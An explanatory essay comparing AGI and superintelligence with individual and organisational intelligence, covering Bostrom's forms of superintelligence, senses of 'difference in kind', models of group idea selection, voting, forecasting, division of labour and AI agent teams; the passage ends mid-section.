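# Is AGI different in degree or in kind from human and organisational intelligence?

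## What "difference in degree" and "difference in kind" mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle the broad range of thinking people do, rather than one narrow job such as playing chess. Companies and scientific communities already do things that no single person can, although they consist of people and their tools. AGI would differ in degree if it only supplied more of what minds and organisations already provide, and in kind if it had abilities that no person or group could have. People debating this question often use the two phrases in different senses.

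Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares Boeing with one of its own engineers. The best airliner the company can design is probably far better than the best one the engineer could design alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the design takes 5,000 engineers five years. That is 25,000 years of work, or 625 forty-year careers. No single engineer could do that much, yet each person on the project does ordinary engineering work. Now suppose that a single AGI designs an equally good aircraft in a month. Is it more like a whole company or a very fast engineer? Would the answer change if the aircraft worked on principles that nobody at Boeing could understand?

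### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI disagree mostly about scope. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether a system must cover anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important part of what humans can do. It puts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which measures an agent's ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, at the wide end. OpenAI's charter is at the narrow end, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the human range, defining AGI as a system that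 matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for this in ten areas of cognition, each worth ten points out of a hundred.

Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It tests this claim against six positions on what AGI is. Only the definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychometric tests or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The economic definition gave no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and under the sixth position, AGI is not a yes-or-no question. These verdicts will have dated, but they differ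 because the definitions differ, and better systems do not remove that disagreement.

Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude the combined knowledge and skills of all educated adults from their standard for AGI. A system with a perfect score would therefore match one capable person in every area, but might still be much less capable than an organisation such as Boeing.

From here on, AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. This definition sets a minimum but no maximum, so it leaves open how an AGI would compare with a company. It also leaves out physical skill and consciousness. "Wide range" is vague, and researchers disagree about whether generality comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues class a system as either narrow or general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count five levels, the highest of which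 covers every human cognitive task.

Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive domains. Some tasks leave no room to exceed anyone, and for those Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, asks only for optimal play: no superintelligence can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. Writers also differ about whom the system has to exceed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compares it with the best current human minds. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, set the bar at large organisations of humans. On their usage a superintelligence outdoes Boeing by definition, though it could still do so merely by having more of what Boeing has. (Whether companies are themselves superintelligent is a separate dispute; Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*,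 thought not.)

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book splits superintelligence into three forms, without any argument that there could be no others.

Speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. His example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, because four hours at that rate amount to about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

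Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any cognitive system today. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth's seven thousand trillion people would include 700,000 such scientists at once. Since the definition takes the present as its baseline, the threshold changes over time. Bostrom notes that today's humanity, whose population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, might count as approaching superintelligence by the standards of that time.

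The third form, quality superintelligence, is harder to pin down. Bostrom defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", which is circular because it uses "qualitatively" to explain quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, gives a more usable definition, which is a system that can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom uses two analogies. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, yet they cannot reason abstractly nearly as well, so something other than quantity must account for the gap. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes although they are normal in most other respects, so ordinary musical perception depends on special circuitry as well as general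 brainpower. There may be other such talents that no human has but that a differently built mind of the same size could have.

Bostrom then compares the forms by their direct reach, meaning the tasks a system can do itself, and their indirect reach, which also includes whatever it can get done by first building another system. The forms differ in direct reach but have no definite ranking. Speed helps most with a long series of steps that must be done in order. A collective does best where the work splits into parts or needs many different skills. Quality superintelligence would be, "in some vague sense", the most capable, since it could solve problems that are for practical purposes beyond the other two. All three have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others.

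Present-day humanity belongs to the same class by this measure, assuming people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. That is a large assumption, and it doesn't specify when they would succeed. Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could produce the others sooner than we could produce any of them. The aircraft case is a smaller example. An engineer who founds a company and hires 5,000 colleagues has brought an airliner within indirect reach, but the engineer's direct reach hasn't changed. So the claim that AGI could do nothing humans could not do may be right about indirect reach and wrong about direct reach.

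### Four senses of "kind"

The philosopher Mortimer Adler defines both terms plainly in *Intellect* (2020), a reissue of older work on what separates humans from other animals. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as with a longer and a shorter runway. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as with a triangle, which has angles, and a circle, which has none.

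Taken literally, the second definition is very easy to satisfy. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a RAND paper on Adler's earlier book on the subject, observed that by this standard a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Economos also pointed out that a volume of gas has a temperature and a single molecule does not, but that this is more because temperature is not defined for single molecules than because the molecule lacks a power. Similarly, a committee can have a quorum and none of its members can, but this implies nothing about intelligence. A claim of difference in kind is about intelligence only if it concerns a task or the way a system does it. Four such claims are common.

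A difference in kind in principle exists when one system can do something that the other could not do with any amount of time, memory or members. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, however many steps they take, but it becomes possible if the straightedge has two marks on it. Differences of this sort are much harder to find between minds. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer which, on the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Bostrom grants that each of his three forms of superintelligence could simulate one if it had unlimited time and memory, and that an average person with endless scrap paper could too. If intelligence is only computation, the engineer, the company and the superintelligence can all in principle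 do the same things.

Bostrom replies that nobody has unlimited paper. A person with an IQ of 85 could learn to follow the rules of a Turing machine but would presumably still never come up with general relativity. This is a difference in kind in practice, meaning that one system can do a task that the other could do only with time, memory or members it can never have. The lone engineer, for example, would need 625 careers to design an airliner.

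Sometimes a quantity rises smoothly and a task becomes possible all at once. Adler's two runways differ only in length, but an airliner that needs 2,500 metres to land when loaded can use the 3,000-metre runway and not the 2,000-metre one. This is a threshold difference. Adler's own example is water. People can walk on it when it is frozen and swim in it when it is liquid, although the underlying difference is only in the motion of the molecules. He called such differences "superficial", an unfortunate word, since they can matter a great deal in practice. He kept "radical" for differences in kind that no underlying difference in degree explains. He hesitated to offer even one example outside the human mind, because he expected somebody to find an underlying difference in degree.

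The fourth sense is about structure, meaning a system's parts and operations, rather than scores. A slide rule and a pocket calculator can both multiply 2.5 by 3.2 and get 8, but the slide rule does it by adding lengths and the calculator by switching circuits. An AGI could likewise differ structurally from a human brain or a company without being better than either at designing aircraft.

The same two systems can differ in degree by one test and in kind by another. The engineer and an emulation of the engineer's brain running at a million times the speed can in principle do the same things, but in practice they differ in kind because the emulation could get through 25,000 years of design work in about nine days. There is also a threshold between them, since the work does not fit into a forty-year career at 600 times human speed but does at 650 times, even though only the speed has changed.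 Whether they differ in kind structurally depends on the level of description, because the emulation copies the brain's organisation but replaces its cells with software.

The example slightly overstates the benefit of speed. A designer who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for wind tunnel tests, and Bostrom concedes that a human-like mind might not stay sane for thousands of subjective years. If its memory capacity were fixed, it would also eventually have to forget something for each new thing it learned. An emulation with these limits might never finish the aircraft, so the practical difference could be smaller than the ratio of speeds suggests.

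### The continuum fallacy and its opposite

One can list many intermediate cases between the engineer and the AGI: a team of ten, a department, a company, a company with good software, a company where software does most of the work. No single step seems to introduce something new. Concluding from this that the AGI is only another company, or even another engineer, would be the continuum fallacy, which Arbital warns against in connection with this very comparison. In the ancient version, adding one grain of sand never turns a non-heap into a heap, yet a grain is not a dune. Intermediate cases show that the border is blurred, or that nobody has drawn it, but they don't show that the ends are alike.

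They still have some value as evidence. If every step in a row adds only more of the same ingredient, that counts against a structural difference between the ends. But it doesn't rule out threshold differences or differences in practice, as the runway example shows. Arbital's remedy is to ask which particular thresholds of ability a company meets, rather than whether it is "like" a superintelligence in general.

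The opposite mistake is to take the size of a very large gap as proof of a difference in kind. Economos, summarising Adler, calls such a gap a merely apparent difference in kind, where two things are far apart on one scale and no intermediate case happens to be available. MegaEarth, for example, has a million times as many people as Earth, but that factor alone does not show that there is any problem Earth could not solve given more time. To show that the gap amounts to a difference in kind in practice, one would have to name a task and explain why the smaller system can never have enough time or members for it.

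The same worry applies to Bostrom's comparison with apes. The species between us and our last common ancestor with chimpanzees are extinct, and if they were all still alive, the difference might look more gradual. Bostrom attributes the leap in human cognitive ability to relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organisation, which fits a threshold difference at least as well as a difference in kind.

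A single test result can lead to both mistakes. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, it scored 57 out of 100, which looks like a little over half the ability of an educated adult. In one of the ten areas, the long-term storage of new memories, it scored zero. The total suggests a difference in degree and the zero a difference in kind, but a system can score zero either because it has no mechanism for the task or because its mechanism is too weak to answer even the easiest question. Telling these apart requires looking at how the model works.

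## Picking the best of many people's ideas

A group can outdo its members without any of them becoming cleverer. The simplest way is for everyone to suggest an answer to the same problem and for the group to keep the best one. Unlike specialisation, this doesn't require splitting the problem into parts, so it suits tasks such as thinking of a strategy.

### Miles's model

For a video on whether corporations resemble superintelligent AI, the AI safety video maker Robert Miles built a small model of a group that looks at all its members' ideas and keeps the best. The model draws the quality of each person's idea at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two ideas in three fall between 80 and 120, and about one in fifteen reaches 130. Everyone has the same distribution, so nobody is better on average.

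Miles ran a simulation, but there is also a formula. The average quality of the best of n ideas is

mean + SD × m(n),

where SD is the standard deviation and m(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows roughly as √(2 ln n). This is because the chance of an idea z standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2), and the best of n ideas tends to lie where that chance is about one in n. Setting the two equal gives z = √(2 ln n). The approximation is somewhat too high for small groups (3.7 instead of 3.2 for 1,000 people), but it shows how slowly the benefit grows.

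| People | m(n) | Average best idea (SD 20) | Figure Miles gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 | 107 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 | about 135 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 228 | none |

The figures Miles gives in the video are too low for a standard deviation of 20. They fit one of 10 to 12, so he may have run the simulation with a narrower curve than the one he describes. Groups do better under the corrected figures, but he is still right that the returns diminish. Going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points, and the next 900 people add only 15.

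Miles calls the team of a thousand "clearly superintelligent", at least at this one task. If the scores of individual ideas have a standard deviation of 20, the team's best idea scores above 152 in 99 cases out of 100. A single person reaches that level about once in 220 attempts.

### Shared mistakes and imperfect judges

Miles himself thinks the model is too optimistic about companies, because people's ideas are not independent and somebody has to recognise the best one. Simple formulas can correct for both problems.

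Colleagues often have the same training and read the same books, so they tend to do well or badly on the same problems. Let ρ be the correlation between the quality of two people's ideas. Each idea's quality then has a part that the whole group shares and a part of its own. Choosing among the ideas cannot improve the shared part, so the average best idea becomes

mean + SD × √(1 − ρ) × m(n).

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.5, the best idea typically scores 146, compared with 165 if the ideas were independent. About 56 independent people would do as well. The shared part of the scores also makes the group less dependable. On about one problem in six, it lowers every idea's score by 14 points or more, and the best of the thousand then typically scores 132 or less.

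The other correction is for the judge. Suppose that the judge gives every idea a score, that the scores have a correlation of r with true quality, and that the group adopts the idea with the highest score. Some ideas get high scores because they are good and others because the judge overrated them. The idea that the group adopts has an average quality of

mean + SD × r × m(n).

With 1,000 independent people and an r of 0.5, the chosen idea scores 132 on average, about what a perfect judge would get from twelve people. If the ideas also have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and r measures how well the judge tells apart ideas for the same problem, the gain shrinks by one factor for the judge's errors and another for the correlation. The average is then 123, about what a perfect judge would get from five independent people.

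This formula assumes that the judge is equally reliable all along the scale. Real judges probably do worst near the top, where ideas are least familiar. Take a manager who turns down anything above 150 because it looks like a mistake. However many people join the team, it will get closer to 150 and never pass it. Miles thinks that companies have a limit of this sort, because it isn't enough for an employee to have a great idea if the people in charge can't see that it is great. (His example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that a commentator at first took for an error.)

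How much this matters depends on how easily people can test an idea. Anyone can check a suggested combination for a safe by trying it. Anyone can also see that a rocket design was bad once the rocket has exploded, but that test is expensive. Miles points out that spotting the fault beforehand, in the blueprints, takes much the same skills as designing a good rocket.

### Ideas that no human could have

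Miles concludes that a team is "never going to think of an idea that no human could think of", whereas AGI has no such limit. The claim about teams is true almost by definition, since every idea in his model comes from one person. But the model doesn't support the contrast with AGI, because a normal distribution has no upper end, so a single person has some chance, however tiny, of producing an idea of any quality. An AI with better ideas would be further along the same scale, which is a difference in degree.

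As the quality sought rises, the number of attempts needed soon becomes impractical. An idea of quality 200 is five standard deviations above the mean and takes about 3.5 million attempts on average. A person having one idea a day would need more than 9,000 years, and a company of 1,000 such people about ten. Quality 260 takes about 1.6 × 10^15 attempts. The same company would need over four billion years, so in practice it differs in kind from any AI whose ordinary ideas are that good. All eight billion people on Earth, working on nothing else, would need about 550 years to reach quality 260. At quality 300 even they would need 45 billion years, more than three times the age of the universe. These times assume independent attempts and a perfect judge, so they are too short.

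They also rely on the far tail of a bell curve, which Miles chose for convenience. Nobody has measured how often people have ideas eight standard deviations better than average. If human ideas stopped at 220, groups would stop there too, and an AI that went further would in principle differ from them in kind. The model can't show whether such a ceiling exists. It also can't represent a kind of idea that people can't form, because it puts every idea on one scale.

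It also leaves out an advantage of groups, which is that people can improve each other's ideas as well as accept or reject them. One person may suggest an incomplete idea and another may fix it, and the result can be better than anything either would have produced alone.

### Majority votes

Groups often choose by voting, so the voters are the judge. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. In his theorem, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p. Adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right if p is below one half and more likely if p is above one half, in which case the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

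If three people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. So if most people mistake a brilliant idea for a bad one, a larger electorate will reject it more reliably.

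The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that Condorcet's conclusions are controversial, mainly because they assume voters are independent and real voters are not. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this assumption "notoriously violated" and blame it for the misleading result that large crowds are infallible. They prove a different theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

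Suppose, for example, that the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, and each voter has a 70% chance of getting those right. On the other 20%, the evidence is misleading and each voter has only a 20% chance. A single voter is then right 60% of the time, just as before. A very large crowd gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so it is right 80% of the time, and adding more voters will not improve on that.

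Correlation does not always impose such a limit. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) shows that a suitable voting rule still converges on the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. This can happen if each person in a city of a million shares mistakes with only a hundred acquaintances, because almost every pair of voters is still independent. It does not happen if everyone relies on the same newspaper, because the correlation then remains however large the city becomes.

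### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, widely considered the strongest chess player in history, played one game over the internet against a World Team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had about a day per move, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Microsoft, which hosted the game, gave the team a discussion forum and four advisers aged 14 to 19, who each published a recommendation. In 1996 the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters.

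Kasparov won, but it took him 62 moves and four months, and he said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Miles uses the game as an example of how badly groups combine their intelligence at strategy. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that large groups can solve creative problems "well beyond the reach of any of them alone". Miles is comparing the World Team with Kasparov, the best player in the world, while Nielsen claims that the team played better than any of its members.

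Much of the credit goes to one adviser, the 15-year-old American player Irina Krush. She read the forum, corresponded with stronger players and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, so people did not waste time on lines others had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the team followed her recommendation every time.

*The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how the ideas came from several people. Krush found the surprising queen move on turn 10, which nobody had played in a recorded game, while looking at positions on a pocket chess set. The Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman thought of the key pawn move on turn 18. A forum member called "Yasha" first suggested another pawn move on turn 26, but Krush was not confident enough to recommend it until a grandmaster, Ron Henley, spent a night solving the variations that worried her. It then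 won the vote by 42.61% to 42.14%. Under Miles's model, this move would count as one person's idea, although it took at least three people to get it played.

Most voters contributed no chess ideas. Krush and Regan estimate that casual voters cast 90–95% of the votes, and on one turn 2.4% of votes were for illegal moves. The voting rule limited the harm from bad votes because they tended to scatter across many moves. If 4,500 people choose at random among 30 moves, each move gets about 150 votes, and 500 people who follow the same good advice decide the result.

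The team's judging failed near the end, on turn 54, when it played a pawn move that Krush had recommended. Étienne Bacrot, another of the advisers, had recommended moving the queen to the centre of the board. Exhaustive computer analysis later showed that Bacrot's move would have held a draw and that Krush's lost by force. The team had a good enough idea available and chose a worse one, which is the loss that r represents in the formula.

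A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought the World Team's success came more from Krush and Khalifman than from mass collaboration. Slow play also helped, because people could move the pieces on a real board and look things up, which reduced Kasparov's advantage in calculating in his head. The commenter put Kasparov only about 150 rating points above Khalifman, which under the standard rating formula would give Khalifman about 30% of the points in games between them. Both sides used computers, and Kasparov had human helpers and read the World Team's forum during the game. Nobody tested how Khalifman would have done alone with the same time, so it is uncertain whether the team was stronger than its best member.

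Later games had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, checkmated a team of around 70,000 in 2024, according to Paul in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 more than 143,000 people with five coaches drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, who praised their "very, very sound chess". But on the fifth move 35% of them voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of being played, as TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*.

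### Pooled forecasts

Averaging numerical estimates works better than picking one, because nobody has to know whose estimate is best. In a classroom experiment, the finance writer Jack Treynor asked 56 students to guess how many beans were in a jar. The jar held 850 beans, the average guess was 871, and only one student came closer. That student would probably not have been the closest with the next jar, so over many jars the average could be more accurate than any student in the class.

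Whether it does depends on how much the members' errors overlap. If n forecasters each have a typical error of e, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 100 forecasters each have a typical error of 10, their average is off by about 1 when their errors are independent and by about 5 when the correlation between their errors is 0.25. In the second case, the average would be more accurate than a single forecaster with a typical error of 7, but less accurate than one with an error of 4. Adding more people would hardly help, since even an infinite number of them would leave an error of 5.

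Pooling can also justify an answer more extreme than any member's. Suppose three engineers are estimating the chance that a new aircraft will pass certification this year. Each starts at 50%, then sees a separate piece of good news and moves to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the three pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the group can multiply the odds, which gives (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a 93% chance. A plain average would stay at 70%. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, pushed its pooled forecasts towards 0% or 100% for this reason, and won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency ran in the early 2010s.

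Here the group reaches an answer that none of its members had reached, but any of the engineers could have worked out the 93% after hearing what the other two knew. The group's advantage is having more evidence, which is a difference in degree.

### When a group is only as good as its best member

For some tasks, pooling adds almost nothing. Miles suggests that a company that had to win a match of the strategy game StarCraft would hire the best player it could find and would then play exactly as well as that player. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that if several people can solve maths problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, society as a whole can't solve a 10 either. The first AI that can is only slightly better than the best human, but it passes all of society at the same moment. That would be a threshold difference,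 because a small improvement in ability lets the AI solve a problem that no group of people could.

The argument works if people have fixed abilities and cannot combine them. In Miles's model, everyone is equally able and the best idea comes from whoever is lucky. An AI whose ideas averaged 110 would be better on average than any person in that model, but still far worse than a team of a thousand, whose best idea averages 165. Real mathematicians are somewhere in between. Some are consistently better than others, but they also have lucky days and use each other's partial results, so several people who can each solve a problem of difficulty 9 might solve a 10 together.

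Grace makes the point in a footnote, as a possible exception to her main argument. She argues that most of what people achieve depends on large numbers of them, so we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to match a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, joined it.

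Even where the first AI to pass the best person also passes every organisation, its lead may be brief. To keep his comparison simple, Miles assumes that corporations don't use AI. But a company that used the new system would gain a new best member, and could do as well as the AI on tasks of this sort, as long as its managers accepted answers they could not have found themselves.

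## Dividing work among people and among copies of software

Choosing the best idea uses one member's work and throws the rest away. Organisations usually get more from their members by giving each a different part of the job. How well this works depends on how easily the job divides and how much the people doing the parts need to communicate.

### Specialisation

An aircraft company can hire one person for engines, another for aerodynamics and a third for structures. Miles pictures each specialist's skills as a tall, narrow peak over one field, and the team's skills as the outline of all the peaks together. The outline is much wider than any one peak, but in each field it is only as high as the best specialist. On this picture, specialisation gives a group a superhuman range of skills but not superhuman ability in any one field.

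That is true of one field at a time, but an aircraft depends on several at once. The distance a jet can fly is roughly proportional to the efficiency of its engines, times its ratio of lift to drag, times a third factor that grows as its structure gets lighter. A lone designer who did 20% worse than the specialists on each factor would get an aircraft with about half the range (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Nobody has time to learn all the fields properly. If each takes ten years, a forty-year career has room for four, and an airliner needs dozens. So the difference is in practice one of kind, because no person could design the whole aircraft as well as the team does, although some person could have designed each part.

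Combining fields can also improve the work within one of them. Early in 1953 the biologist James Watson was trying to fit together the four bases of DNA, using textbook diagrams that showed two of them in the wrong chemical form. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared his office, told him about the mistake, and Watson soon found how the bases pair. Miles's picture leaves out cases like this, where a discovery in biology depended on a chemist's knowledge, because it fixes the height of each peak in advance.

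Watson was lucky in who shared his office, though. Someone with the missing knowledge has to hear about the problem and see that the knowledge is relevant. A single mind that knew both fields would not need that luck. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) credits AI agents with "a breadth of knowledge surpassing any person", so software may already have this advantage.

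### Work that has to happen in order

Adding up a thousand numbers is easy to divide, because ten people can each add a hundred and then one of them can add the ten totals. Forecasting a week's weather day by day is harder to divide, because nobody can start on Tuesday before Monday is finished. Most jobs include both kinds of work.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how strongly the second sort limits the benefit of adding workers. If s workers can share a fraction p of a job, and the rest must happen in order, the job gets faster by a factor of

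1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If 90% of a job can be done in parallel, ten workers finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes just as long however many there are.

Even a small share of serial work limits how much adding people can speed up a project. The airliner that takes 5,000 engineers five years requires 25,000 years of work, which they can finish in that time only if none of it is serial. If 0.01% is serial, that part takes two and a half years, and the company needs about 10,000 engineers to do the rest in the remaining two and a half. If 0.02% is serial, that part takes all five years, leaving no time for the rest however many engineers the company hires.

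A faster worker also shortens the serial part of a job. An engineer who thinks a thousand times faster can finish a job that consists only of thinking in a thousandth of the time. But Amdahl's law still applies to any time the engineer spends waiting. If wind tunnel tests took up a tenth of the original schedule, faster thinking can't make the project more than ten times faster.

AI research may have a bottleneck of this sort. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that OpenAI's use of tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) grew 124-fold per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. One possible reason is that experiments need scarce computers, and more thinking does not provide more of them. The two figures are not enough to confirm this, because some of the tokens may have been used for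 work other than experiments.

### Throughput and latency

Throughput is how much work a system finishes in a given time, and latency is how long a single piece of work takes. If each person at a help desk takes ten minutes to answer a question, a hundred people can answer 600 questions an hour and a thousand can answer 6,000, but each answer still takes ten minutes. Hiring has raised throughput but has not changed latency, or as Arbital puts it, "speed does not parallelize". In a real company, latency often gets worse with more staff, because questions pass from one desk to another.

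Organisations partly get round this by planning ahead. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, and the company may have spent months working out where to put staff and what they should do. But planning only helps in situations that somebody foresaw.

The same guide suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can. One person running at a thousand times normal speed could do the jobs of a thousand people one after another, but a thousand people can't replace the fast person when each step depends on the one before. A possible exception is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, though according to the guide a fast mind could take different approaches at different times. This assumes that one mind has room for everything the thousand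 people know, or time to relearn it.

### The cost of talking

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Suppose every pair has to talk for half an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours. Ten people then have 355 hours a week left for other work. Forty people have 820 hours, the most any group can have under these assumptions. With 81 people, the conversations take up everyone's full 40 hours. The software engineer Frederick Brooks had this kind of time spent on communication in mind when he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

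Companies avoid most of these conversations by having managers. A coordinator and 99 other people need only 99 links. But one person can't pass on everything that 99 people know, so the coordinator has to summarise. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, describe the cost with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C all the available information that bears on it, and M a message that somebody writes from C. Then

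I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. A single mind that makes full use of C will therefore do at least as well as a team whose members see only messages.

Sometimes part of the information is useless without the rest. In an example from *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), three people each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the total is odd. Any two who compare digits still have only a 50% chance of being right, but all three together can be certain. Single digits are easy to pass on, but suppose each person has a thousand-page file and the answer depends on one detail in each. Nobody can tell from one file which detail matters, so a short summary will probably leave it out. If everyone read all three files, they would no longer be dividing the work.

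Problems like this may need one mind that holds everything at once. Two colleagues talking exchange only perhaps 150 words a minute, while about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. But people also have notes, diagrams and plenty of time, and it is hard to name an important problem that they could never break into pieces small enough for one person to hold in mind.

### Measurements on human groups

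Some groups may have more general ability than others, as some people do. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010) by randomly assigning 699 people to 192 groups and giving them tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming, negotiations and moral decisions. The first of their two studies had 40 groups of three, which worked for up to five hours, and the second had 152 groups of two to five. Groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at the others, and the researchers named the common factor c. This factor did not correlate strongly with the average or the highest individual intelligence in a group, but it did correlate with the members' average social sensitivity and with how evenly they shared the talking.

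Later studies disagree about how much individual intelligence matters. In three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found in 2017 that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people. They found the c factor again, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. A group with a high c is better at many things than a group with a low c, which is a difference in degree. Because all these studies compare small groups with each other, they don't show what a thousand people could do that one person couldn't.

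Across whole industries, adding researchers seems to bring smaller and smaller gains. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace. But they measured output by the rate of growth. Each doubling adds more transistors than all the earlier ones together, so researchers look much more productive if one counts the transistors they add.

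A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, because scientists can't read or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. Another commenter, who had done research on graphene, thought that the easy discoveries were gone. The first graphene experiments needed a flake and a few wires, while later ones needed several layers in exact positions on a perfectly clean surface. People who list great advances may also pick about the same number per generation, regardless of how many advances there were. Researchers who could share their memories might escape the problem of organisation, but any increase in the difficulty of the remaining problems will affect software too.

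### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model, that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Researchers can run the same agent alone and in a team, with the same total budget each time, which is a cleaner comparison than is possible with people.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. On financial analysis, single agents scored 34.9% on average and teams with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. In a team, one agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, whereas a single agent studied them in turn and covered less. On a planning task about crafting objects, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked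 up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted the object. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

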